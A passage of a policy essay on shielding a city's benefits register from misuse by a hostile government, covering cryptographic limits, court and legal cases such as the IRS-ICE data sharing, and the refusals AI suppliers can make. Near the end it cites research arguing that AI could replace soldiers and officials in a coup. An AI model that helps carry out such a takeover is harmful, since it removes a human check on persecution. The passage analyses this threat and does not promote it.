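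Police could use this too. In 2010 the FBI collected records on more than 150,000 phones to find one that had been near several bank robberies. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) builds on research into finding unknown suspects without exposing everyone else's records, and also covers tracing a suspect's contacts. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the police are investigating, so a protocol that finds the phone present at three robberies would also find the phones present at three protests.

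The protocol also doesn't check whether a list is reasonable. A hostile government could submit the classifier's 25,800 names and learn which of them are on the register. Some versions of the protocol can also return the address attached to each match. The city could require a judge to sign every entry and refuse lists of more than, say, 100 names. The benefits office would see that a list was suspiciously long even though it couldn't read the names. None of this helps if the government also controls the benefits office, because it can then take the register.

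In 2015, Estonia used a related method to study whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate on time. The study linked about ten million tax records with more than half a million education records. Three organizations each held random-looking parts of the data and did the calculation jointly. Two of the three were government bodies, so the arrangement protected people better from a curious analyst than from a hostile cabinet.

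### Hardware that proves which program is running

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner normally can't read. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Someone outside that computer holds the decryption key for the data, and releases it only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the approved program. Engineers call this remote attestation. If the approved program opens one record at a time, a version modified to export everything has a different hash and doesn't get the key.

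The messaging app Signal uses such hardware to tell people which of their contacts have the app, without letting its own staff read their address books. Apple does something similar with AI requests that iPhones send to its servers. It publishes the server software, and phones send data only to servers that prove they are running a published version. Outside researchers can therefore see when Apple changes the software.

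In the example city, the strength of this limit depends largely on who approves programs. If the city approves them, a new mayor can approve the export tool. If a court or a foreign institution approves them, it receives a request to approve the tool as "maintenance software" and has to decide whether to examine the code.

The operator also has physical access to the machine. In 2025, several research teams broke the protection on widely used Intel and AMD server chips by placing devices between the processor and its memory. The cheapest device cost about $50. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what the chips are meant to resist. That may be acceptable for a company renting space in a guarded data center, but a captured city government can open its own servers and attach such a device.

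### A key that takes five of seven holders

A threshold key is split among *n* holders so that any *t* of them together can use it and fewer cannot. The usual method hides the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and five determine a curve of this form:

*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴*

The key is *s*, and the other coefficients are random. Each of seven holders gets one point on the curve. Any five can work out the curve and therefore *s*. Four learn nothing about *s*, because for every possible *s*, some curve fits their points. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) In the safer designs, five holders each calculate part of the decryption, and the parts together produce the readable record without anyone reassembling the key.

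If a government can force each holder to cooperate with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets at least five is:

*P = 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷*

The chance is about 3% if *p* is 0.3. If *p* is 0.8, it is about 85%, which is slightly worse than trusting one holder. Splitting helps only when *p* is below about 0.75, so the choice of holders matters more than the cryptography.

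The US government made a poor choice in the 1990s when it split the key to each Clipper chip, an encryption device, between two agencies of the same executive branch. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a Chinese proposal for tracing the people behind AI agents, has the same weakness. It uses no cryptographic threshold and relies on separate agencies each knowing only part of the answer.

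Suppose instead that the example city chooses some holders abroad. The national government can command every holder at home, and each foreign holder has a 10% chance of giving in. With five holders at home, the government is certain to get the key. With four at home and three abroad, the chance is 27%, and with three at home and four abroad, it is about 5%. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, chose holders this way in 2010, when it gave seven people from seven countries parts of the backup for that system's main signing key. Restoring the key takes five of the seven parts.

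Foreign holders have to know when to refuse. Varia (2018), in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, lists splitting keys between governments as one option, but warns that technology companies have had trouble telling whether a request comes from the police and has a court's approval. After a coup, an email from the benefits office might look the same as before. The holders and the city should agree in advance on what would make the holders stop cooperating, such as a suspended court or a request for more than a few hundred records.

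A threshold key also works badly for records in daily use. To pay every resident each month, the payment program has to read every name, address and bank account. A new government could replace the program with one that saves a copy of each record it reads, and within a month it would have them all without making any unusual request. The city should reserve the threshold key for data that payments don't need, such as caseworkers' notes, birthplaces and old addresses.

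The table shows what happens if a new government installs its own software, orders staff to sign whatever it needs, or demands an export for "maintenance".

| Limit | New software | Orders to staff | Export for "maintenance" | Who might notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access rights | Ignores them | An administrator grants access to everyone | Gives a readable copy | Only the operator's staff |
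| Reasons and logs | Stops logging | Staff type an acceptable reason | Looks like a routine backup | Outsiders who check the published totals |
| Quotas | Removes the limit | Many staff search at once | Involves no lookups | The same outsiders, if lookups jump |
| Private set intersection | Submits any list | An official signs the list | The register's owner exports its own file | The other party, from the length of the list |
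| Secure hardware | Doesn't get the key | The approver accepts the new program | Gives an unreadable copy | Whoever approves programs, and the public if they publish them |
| Threshold key | Copies records as staff open them | Five holders have to agree | Gives an unreadable copy | The holders whom the government asks |

A government may forbid people who notice its requests for data from talking about them. Data holders could prepare for this by publishing, from the start, a monthly count of the requests they receive, so that a missing report serves as a warning.

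### Losing access

Splitting a key can also lock out its rightful users. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association decided to require only two of the three keys in future.

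That change makes a lockout less likely but coercion easier. The table is based on an assumed 5% chance that each holder will be unable to help when needed.

| Holders needed | Release if *p* is 0.3 | Release if *p* is 0.8 | Lockout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 2.7% | 51% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 22% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 21% | 30% |

Requiring five of seven is about as safe against moderate pressure as requiring three of three, and far less likely to fail by accident. If a regime can coerce almost anyone, only a requirement for all seven helps much, but the city then locks itself out nearly a third of the time.

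Spare keys don't help if one fault can disable them all. In March 2026, all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, and officials couldn't count 2,048 votes, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). *Incident de Bale Ville examen des processus et definition de mesures* (2026) reports that the canton blamed a USB stick, not the voting system, and commissioned an outside review, while prosecutors opened a criminal case. In a benefits office, a similar failure would leave people without money for food. Managers would be tempted to keep an unencrypted copy of the data in case the keys failed, and a hostile government would take that copy first.

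### Court orders on a public ledger

Cryptographers have mostly studied accountable access for police investigations, in which some secrecy is legitimate because a suspect who learns of the surveillance can destroy evidence. American courts often seal surveillance orders, and the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith has complained that courts then forget many of them. Frankle and colleagues designed a public ledger that would show whether officials follow the rules without revealing whom they are investigating:

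1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the secrecy ends. The commitment reveals nothing about the order, but the judge can't later pass off a different order as the original.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order on the ledger.
3. The company posts a commitment to its response and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
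4. The courts calculate national totals together. Each judge splits their own figure into 12 random-looking parts, one for each regional appeals court, so that no court sees another's cases.

Anyone could then see a request made without a valid order, or a seal that had expired. But the police and the company could agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the trial judge to ask for the ledger entries when the evidence comes to court. This leaves a serious gap in protection against persecution, because people whom a government interns or deports without trial never see a trial judge. The design also assumes that the courts themselves follow the protocol.

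MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted Smith as hoping that court administrators would embrace the idea "once this proof of concept becomes reality". No court is known to have done so.

Transparent decryption combines a public log with a threshold key. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes trustees that are simple automatic programs, each with a share of the key. A trustee does its part of a decryption only after receiving proof that the request is in the log and that nobody has removed earlier entries. The log is a tree of hashes, so the proof is short, about 20 hashes for a million entries. In the example city, a resident could check the log to see whether anyone had opened her caseworker's notes. If the city blocked her from the log, she should assume that someone had opened them.

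Cheval and colleagues used verification software to prove that a person who can read the log will find an entry for any decryption of her data. The proof assumes that the trustees behave correctly. If the government can reprogram enough of them, it can decrypt data without leaving an entry.

The log itself is proven technology. Web browsers already use public logs to check the certificates that identify websites, and at least one company had begun building transparent decryption products by 2023. Logging what AI systems do with data is harder. Barez and colleagues list cryptographically verifiable audit logs among the field's unsolved problems, and report that governments almost never get AI systems with safeguards on by default.

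*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a system meant to remove the need to trust whoever holds the key. Police must publish certain facts about a warrant before it takes effect, and the key should be mathematically useless until they do (Kaptchuk, *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*). The system can also enforce a public policy, such as a maximum number of targets. A warrant for all 20,000 members of the minority would then fail even if a judge had signed it.

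Green and colleagues show how to build this from existing tools for messages sent after a warrant takes effect. For data stored earlier, they prove that any solution requires a form of witness encryption, which was far from practical use when they wrote. It replaces the decryption key with a proof that something has happened, in this case that a warrant has been published. A benefits register is the harder case because all of its data exist before anyone asks for a warrant.

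A later proposal, *Seldom* (2024), adds that if an agency abuses its access, someone must be able to revoke that access in a way that users can see. Revocation requires an authority willing to act against the agency.

### Making each decryption expensive

Another approach lets the authorities decrypt whatever they want but makes them pay for it. Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed deliberately weakened keys that a government could find by trying every possibility, at a total cost for *n* messages of:

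*C = I + M × n*

*I* is the cost of an initial puzzle that keeps ordinary criminals out, and *M* is the cost of each message. In CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), Wright put *I* at roughly $150 million to $2 billion and *M* at $1,000 to $1 million, mostly for electricity.

*A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) applies this to stored records by giving each record its own key. In its example, a key costs $8 to break and each person makes 100 phone calls a month. Each year, watching one suspect would cost about $10,000, and watching all 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion.

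The method gives a small minority less protection. Decrypting one record for each of the minority's 20,000 members in the example city would cost $160,000 at $8 each, while decrypting the whole register would cost $8 million. The method protects the two-year log better. Decrypting all 209 million entries would cost about $1.7 billion, although the minority's share would cost only about $33 million. The method also works only if the office keeps no ordinary key, because a government would demand that key instead. It therefore suits records that staff almost never read.

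Falling computing costs would weaken the protection further. If costs halved every two years, a key that costs $8 to break would cost 25 cents after ten years. The city could re-encrypt its own files with stronger keys, but not a copy that somebody had already taken.

Green and colleagues doubt that police would accept high costs in legitimate investigations, and point out that the method does little to detect a stolen key. Wright acknowledged that CyberWire has a more basic limit, since nothing would stop the leader of a country like North Korea from spending whatever it took to find critics. The price restrains a government that has other uses for the money and has to explain its budget.

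### Whether a limited search invites a wider one

In August 2021 Apple proposed checking iPhone photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before the phones uploaded them to iCloud. The design used several of the limits above. A form of private set intersection compared a fingerprint of each photograph with an encrypted list, and a threshold scheme kept Apple from examining the matches until an account had about 30. Apple said it would include an image in the list only if child-safety organizations under at least two governments had it in their own lists.

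Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that such limits were largely illusory. Only a policy decision would keep other pictures off the list, and a software update could extend the scanner to text messages. They warned that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Users couldn't inspect the list, so they wouldn't know if a government had added lawful pictures that it disliked.

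Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other material to the list. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote that they had found no reason why scanning on phones couldn't be safe in many situations. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer showed how outside groups could certify the list, how a company could prove that a particular lawful picture wasn't on it, and how users could eventually learn of false matches. These measures would make it much harder to alter the list secretly, but they wouldn't stop a parliament from openly ordering a longer one.

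Another argument for building a limited system is that it could prevent a worse one. Wright told Route Fifty in *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018) that companies might adopt costly decryption to avoid a riskier legal mandate.

Some evidence supports Abelson and colleagues. Technology companies first used shared lists of image fingerprints against child abuse, and in 2016 four of the largest announced one for terrorist material. Many people would welcome that change, but it still extended the method to a new kind of content. In Moscow, police needed only a new watchlist to use face recognition against protesters. Nobody seems to have counted the limited systems that stayed limited, so these examples can't show how often such systems expand.

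A finished scanner would also weaken a company's legal position. In 2016 Apple could argue that no court should force it to write new software. If every phone already had a scanner, a government would only have to ask for additions to the list of content it detects. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and defended that decision the following year by arguing, much as its critics had, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

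The objection is weaker for a benefits register. Apple's scanner would have searched photographs the company could not otherwise see, so even a narrow search was new access. The city's ten administrators can already search everything. A captured office could do less if the city replaced that power with a search that returns one record at a time and requires a key partly held by others. But the city has to remove the administrators' access to the full database at the same time. If they keep it, even a carefully limited search for the police adds a new way to use the data without protecting anyone.

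## Laws and oversight that restrict use, and how they have held

When software lets an administrator search the whole benefits register, they can look for members of a minority as easily as for duplicate claims, and only the law prohibits the first kind of search.

A legal limit on data use has five parts: a stated purpose, a list of permitted recipients, conditions for each disclosure, a penalty, and someone able to sue. The table shows what the example city might put in an ordinance for its register and how a later government could get around each part.

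| Part | The city's ordinance | A way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Paying benefits and checking claims | Describe the new use as fraud prevention |
| Permitted recipients | Benefits staff and, for addresses, the health service | Publish a longer list |
| Conditions for each disclosure | A written request that names one person and gives a reason | Accept a file of names with the same reason in every row |
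| Penalty | A fine or prison for an official who discloses unlawfully | Decline to prosecute |
| Someone able to sue | Any resident, and an ombudsman | Abolish the ombudsman, or keep the disclosure secret |

Without independent enforcement, a law depends on the operator's cooperation, because the officials who break it are often the ones who would have to enforce it.

### The US census in 1942

Before the 1940 census, President Roosevelt assured Americans that answering could not harm them. A 1929 law supported this assurance by allowing only the Census Bureau's sworn staff to see individual answers, but it did not restrict statistics about groups.

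Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau was publishing tables of where Japanese Americans lived. It then prepared maps and more detailed tables for the army, by census tract and in some cities by block. Calvert Dedrick, the bureau's statistician in San Francisco, helped the army use them. The army divided the West Coast into 108 areas, each home to about 1,000 Japanese Americans, and removed them one area at a time. Posted notices ordered families to report, so the army did not need names from the census. It removed about 110,000 people, most of them US citizens.

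The tables broke no law because they identified no individual. The confidentiality rule protected microdata, while the army needed mesodata to plan the removals.

The rule soon stopped protecting names as well. The Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942 let the commerce secretary give any census record to another agency for use in the war, regardless of other laws. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson could not establish whether the bureau had released individual records under the Act, but they showed in a 2007 paper on census confidentiality during the war that it had. In August 1943 the treasury secretary asked for the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area while the Secret Service, then part of his department, was investigating a threat against the president. About a week later the bureau supplied a list of 79 people, with details including age, occupation and citizenship.

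The law therefore did nothing to prevent the removals, and it protected names for less than four months after Pearl Harbor. However, the Act required the head of the agency that wanted the data to request it in writing, and such requests let the two historians prove the release 64 years later.

Congress ended the Census Bureau's wartime power to share confidential records in 1947, and the bureau's director apologized in 2000 for its part in the internment of Japanese Americans. The law still leaves a gap for tables covering small areas. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave customs officials tables showing where Arab Americans lived, the second broken down by zip code. This was legal too, because the figures came from published census results.

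### A request for 1.28 million addresses

Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax files against political opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code now forbids disclosure except in listed cases. One exception, section 6103(i)(2), lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to other agencies without a court order. It comes with all five parts of a legal limit:

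- **Purpose:** a criminal investigation or proceeding that isn't about tax, and nothing else.
- **Recipients:** officials "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation or proceeding.
- **Conditions:** a written request giving the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal authority for the investigation, and the reason the information is relevant.
- **Penalty:** up to five years in prison for willful unlawful disclosure.
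- **Someone able to sue:** the taxpayer, who can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure unless the official misread the law in good faith.

An agency requesting a person's address must supply one itself, so investigators must already know something about where the person has lived. This makes it harder to use the tax files as a national address book.

In April 2025 the IRS and ICE signed an agreement to share information about people under final orders to leave the country. ICE then sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for each person's last known address. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS returned 47,289 addresses, or 3.7% of those requested. The IRS found 42,695 of them by matching a name and taxpayer number, without comparing the address in ICE's file with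 its own records. Its software checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code. Some entries had no street name or read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that ICE's file had an incomplete or insufficient address for fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400.

The rule on recipients also failed, since a single ICE employee received all the results. The government argued that an official could meet the requirement even if the investigation began with "a high-level view of agency data". If clerks had spent five minutes checking each request against the law, the job would have taken about 107,000 hours, or a year's work for 54 people. Individual review would therefore have limited the number of lookups, much as a quota would, but the matching program removed that review.

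### Why two appeals came out differently

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on the exchange twice in 2026. In February it upheld a lower court's refusal to block the agreement, and in September another panel upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. The rulings are compatible because the two groups of plaintiffs challenged different things.

Immigrant organizations brought the first case against the agreement itself. The court found that the statute allows the IRS to disclose addresses, since it excludes a taxpayer's identity from the information that needs stronger protection. The statute has no rule against requests that seek only addresses, or seek them in bulk, and the judges declined to add one. They also held that the agreement only clarified existing duties, so courts could not review it as a new policy.

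The Center for Taxpayer Rights and other groups brought the second case, which challenged what the IRS had actually done. In February 2026, while the government's appeal was pending, the agency admitted its errors in court filings, and at a hearing in May the government's lawyer agreed that the implementation had not complied with the law, as Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* (2026) reports. The panel found that the procedure departed from the agreement and was therefore a policy that courts could review. The procedure probably broke the law in two ways. ICE did not have to supply any address for the taxpayer, and nothing restricted the results to people working on the investigation.

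The judges also warned IRS staff about penalties. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, they wrote that the agency was "now on notice twice over" about the defects in its disclosures, and that anyone who repeated them would struggle to claim they had misread the law in good faith.

However, the block still allows disclosures that strictly follow section 6103(i)(2). The February ruling suggests that the IRS could lawfully answer a request from ICE that gave a real address, a reason and a responsible investigator for each person, so the statute makes bulk sharing laborious but does not prohibit it.

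### The addresses ICE already had

The block came in November 2025, about three months after the IRS sent the addresses. It applied only to the IRS, because ICE was not a defendant. Restricting ICE's use of its copy took a separate lawsuit in Massachusetts. In February 2026, about six months after ICE received the addresses, Judge Indira Talwani ordered ICE and the Department of Homeland Security not to view, copy or use the data.

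Judge Talwani did not think that telling ICE to use the data only in criminal cases would be enough. Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* reports that she found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal investigations apart from civil enforcement. Purpose limitation assumes that an agency can make this separation, but an officer who learns an address in a criminal investigation can hardly ignore it when planning a civil arrest.

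The government appealed to the First Circuit, arguing that the community groups had shown no concrete injury and that noncitizens must already give Homeland Security their current addresses. At the hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

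In this case the law stopped further bulk transfers and exposed how the matching worked, but it did not prevent the first transfer. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent* records that the Social Security Administration had also given ICE tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses after a request in February 2025, before the IRS agreement existed. A strict law protecting one agency's files achieves little if another agency holds the same addresses under a weaker law.

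### SAVE and a clause from 1996

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. For nearly four decades, agencies normally looked up one person at a time by immigration file number. The system generally could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States because the immigration service had no records on them.

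In May 2025 Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches, so that election officials could check their voter rolls. D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the new process:

1. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. Homeland Security forwards them to the Social Security Administration.
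3. Social Security reports whether each detail matches, and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead.
4. SAVE passes a result to the state. If it cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the state may have to ask that person for proof.

If a state checks a voter using only part of a Social Security number and Social Security finds a match, Homeland Security receives the full number for its own records. The department then has more data than either the state or the voter gave it. A designer should look for this kind of side effect in any verification service.

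The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice when it changes a system of records in this way. Homeland Security published its notice at the end of October 2025, five months after the launch and a month after the League of Women Voters and others sued. In November a judge refused to suspend the system while the case proceeded because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm.

The same court ruled for them in June 2026. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed the private information of millions of Americans", including citizenship data they knew to be unreliable, and that states were removing citizens from voter rolls as a result (China Daily, *US judge blocks Trump administration's database of Americans' private information*, 2026). *LWV v. DHS Order* (2026) set aside the notices that supported the system. On 4 September the D.C.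 Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal.

Three weeks later the Supreme Court did suspend it, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority relied on section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law. Under that section, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law", no government body or official may restrict the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities. The majority reasoned that this probably overrides confidentiality rules elsewhere in federal law, including those protecting Social Security records. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that section 1373 restrains agencies and officials, not confidentiality statutes. The majority called that distinction "illusory".

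The court accepted that the organizations probably had the right to sue, because the system was likely to affect one of their members, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana. Social Security's records did not show that she had become a citizen, so the state would likely have made her prove it. But suing would do little good if another statute had removed the protection they wanted to enforce.

The expanded system may therefore operate while the appeal continues. So far the law has interrupted the system for about three months at most and produced a detailed public account of its errors.

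The Supreme Court's reasoning matters for systems unrelated to voting, because a clause passed for one purpose can weaken confidentiality rules in other laws, including ones written decades earlier. Lawyers checking a design should therefore search the whole body of law for phrases such as "notwithstanding any other provision". A law can sometimes override confidentiality rules without such a phrase, though broad powers don't always do so. In 2010, for example, the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act's powers to obtain records did not override census confidentiality. It is an open question whether section 1373 would override it for census answers about citizenship.

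In 2019 the federal appeals court in San Francisco interpreted the clause narrowly, reading "information regarding the citizenship or immigration status" to mean a person's legal status and not details such as home addresses. On that reading, the clause would require a benefits office to share any citizenship field it had, but not addresses. An office that does not need to know citizenship could avoid having to share it by not recording it.

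### Aid data from the health department

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) funds cash aid and job training for low-income families. In June 2026, the federal health office that runs it published a notice allowing much wider sharing of recipients' data. *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that the data include immigration status and Social Security numbers, and could go to private organizations as well as other agencies.

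The health department's notice relied on a flexible part of the Privacy Act, which lets an agency disclose records without consent for a "routine use" that the agency defines in a published notice. The use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data, but the agency makes the first judgment about that. *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a complaint by nonprofits, objects that recipients could include any organization helping with undefined "program integrity reviews or projects". The department expanded the list of permitted recipients without a vote in Congress and could begin sharing on 11 August, seven weeks after publishing the notice.

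More than 20 states and the District of Columbia also sued. They later expanded their case to cover a data transfer from September 2025, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families*. Neither lawsuit won an early order blocking the sharing. Law360 reported that the New York judge in the nonprofits' case found no proof of irreparable harm. In late September, Judge James Boasberg in Washington denied the states' request, according to Moore (2026), in *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*. Both decisions concerned temporary relief, so they leave the department free to share the data for now without settling whether the sharing is lawful.

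SAVE's opponents also lost at this early stage, but they won the first full ruling seven months later. The requirement to show irreparable harm suits personal data poorly, because a judge may regard the harm as speculative before an agency shares a file, and no order can reliably retrieve every copy afterward. In the tax case, the D.C. Circuit recognized this problem and said unlawful disclosures were probably "difficult or impossible to remedy". The judges in the other cases wanted more evidence of what would happen to the people concerned.

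In August 2025, a judge in California blocked the use of the health department's Medicaid data for immigration enforcement because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without explaining why. The agencies then published explanations, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the same judge accepted them as grounds for sharing basic details such as addresses. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* quotes the judge as saying that such sharing was "clearly authorized by law".

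A duty to give reasons therefore delayed the sharing by about five months. If a tenth of addresses go out of date in a year, that delay would make only about 4% of them outdated. The delay was useful mainly because it gave patients and clinics time to learn about the new policy. But patients who learned of it could not withdraw an address they had already given, and might reasonably respond by avoiding the doctor.

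### Eurodac

In the European Union, police gained access to asylum seekers' fingerprints entirely through lawful amendments. The Eurodac database began operating in January 2003 to help governments decide which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany after applying in Italy, a fingerprint match would show it. The original regulation allowed no other use. Besides fingerprints, the database held little more than the person's sex, the country and date of the application, and a reference number. It did not record names.

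In 2009 and again in 2012, the European Commission proposed giving police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints. Supporters argued that crime-scene fingerprints might match an asylum seeker who appeared in no police database. The EU's data protection supervisor replied that the Commission had not shown a need for the change, and that already having the data was no reason to use them for something else. The UN refugee agency worried that the searches would stigmatize refugees. The EU adopted the change in 2013, and police access began in July 2015.

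The new regulation let police search the data only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, with reasonable grounds to think the search would help, and only after trying other databases. A separate authority had to approve each request, although it could belong to the same organization as the officers who made it. The regulation also banned routine mass comparisons and generally prohibited giving the data to countries outside the system. Police made only a few hundred searches a year at first, which suggests that the conditions, or a lack of demand, kept the new use small.

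The EU removed a protection from people who had already given their fingerprints. The original rules had blocked access to the fingerprints of recognized refugees. On the day police access began, the EU unblocked them, and police could search them for three years after the person had received protection.

A regulation adopted in 2024 and applicable from June 2026 reverses much of the system's early data minimization. It adds names, face images and copies of identity documents, lowers the minimum age from 14 to six, and extends storage for people caught crossing a border irregularly from 18 months to five years. Controlling irregular migration is now one of the system's stated purposes.

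The original purpose limit kept police out for 12 years. Later legislators were entitled to change it, even for data that officials had collected while it was in force, so no court or regulator could have found them in breach of it. The open procedure let critics argue their case and probably helped secure the conditions on police searches.

### Exemptions for security services

A legislature can also leave a gap in a law from the beginning. Russia's personal data law generally requires written consent before anyone processes biometric data, but it waives consent for defense, security, counterterrorism, transport security and criminal investigation, among other purposes. The 2022 law on the state's biometric system gives people a right not to enroll. That right is useful against a bank that insists on a face scan, but it does not help a protester whom the police recognize from a passport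 photograph.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online and detained him in the metro, apparently with the help of live face recognition. He challenged their use of the technology, and in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the police had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The ruling documented the practice but did not stop it. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in 2022 and had passed a law against carrying out such judgments.

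Exemptions are common in democracies too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to national security, and it allows governments to restrict people's data rights by law for policing and other public purposes. Singapore's promise about TraceTogether failed because an existing criminal procedure law already gave police access to the data.

The scope of an exemption depends partly on whose actions it covers. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice considered national laws that forced telephone companies to retain customers' data or send them to intelligence agencies. The court held that EU privacy law applied, despite governments' argument that national security was their own responsibility, because the companies retaining or transmitting the data were subject to EU law. A designer can use the same distinction by placing the duty on the body that holds a register. For example,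 a rule that the benefits office may not send bulk files to anyone is harder to escape than a rule about what the security service may do with them.

### Writing a limit for the example city

The city could start by making the conditions for disclosure precise enough for software to test. The IRS program accepted any number that looked like a zip code. The city's program could require the police to supply an address that matches the resident's current one in the register. The police could then confirm an address but not discover one, and the classifier's list of 25,800 names would not be enough to obtain any addresses. An honest detective looking for a witness who had moved would need a court order, which would slow down ordinary cases. The city would also have to limit the number of attempts, or the police could try every address until one matched.

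For requests about more than, say, 100 people, the ordinance could require two weeks' notice to a judge and an ombudsman before any data left the office. The order against the IRS includes a similar requirement, and the agency can file its notices under seal to avoid alerting suspects. Notice allows a transfer to be disputed before the data is copied. It would also have helped in the tax case, where the IRS disclosed its errors about six months after sending the addresses.

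A fixed payment for each unlawful disclosure could make it worthwhile to sue on behalf of people who are afraid to appear in court. At $1,000 per disclosure, releasing the records of all 20,000 members of the minority would cost the city $20 million. But that money would come from residents' taxes, so a hostile mayor might not care. Personal liability would put more pressure on the officials who carry out the order. Even when Congress gives people a right to damages, they can't always sue in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that they must also have a concrete injury.

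None of these clauses binds the national parliament, which can override a city ordinance with one sentence of legislation. A constitution is harder to change, and its limits can prevent a use before it starts, as they did with West Germany's census. The 1982 census law allowed municipalities to compare people's answers with the population register and use them to correct it. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April 1983, two weeks before the count. In December the court struck down the comparison, ruling that people must be able to know who holds what information about them and for what purposes. The government rewrote the law and held the census in 1987 without the comparison.

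This worked because a court that could overrule the legislature acted before anyone had collected the answers, and the government obeyed. A city can improve its chances of getting such a ruling by publishing every proposed new use well before it begins. It can also fund an independent group to challenge those uses, paying in advance so that a new council can't cancel the funding.

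## Restrictions set by suppliers of AI models and cloud services

A persecutor who has changed the law still needs people to carry out the persecution, and in the past some of them refused or revealed the plans. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians about the planned roundup of Jews. AI can now do much of the clerical work in such an operation. If it does, a refusal has to come from the model, the company that made it, or the company whose computers it runs on.

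### What a model replaces

Reading the example city's files would take 42 clerks a year. If each clerk independently had a 5% chance of telling a journalist or a neighbor, the chance that at least one of them would talk is 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%. If a language model read the files and two engineers ran it, the chance would fall to about 10%, and the job might take days.

This overstates the loss if clerks rarely object, as in the Dutch registration of Jews, and if police still have to make the arrests. But in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could eventually replace soldiers and officials too, which would remove the need to persuade anyone.

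Clerks also differ from one another, but every copy of a model has had the same training, so a model that does the job at all will probably do it for the whole register. A supplier can also block a task for all of its customers with one decision, which no single clerk could do.

### Where a supplier can refuse

| Restriction | How it works | What the supplier can see | How a government can respond |
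| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms and usage policy | The customer promises not to do certain things | Requests to its own commercial service, but little or nothing on a customer's closed network | Demand other terms, or exclude the supplier |
| Trained behavior | The model declines the request | It doesn't need to see anything | Demand a version that complies, or retrain an open model |
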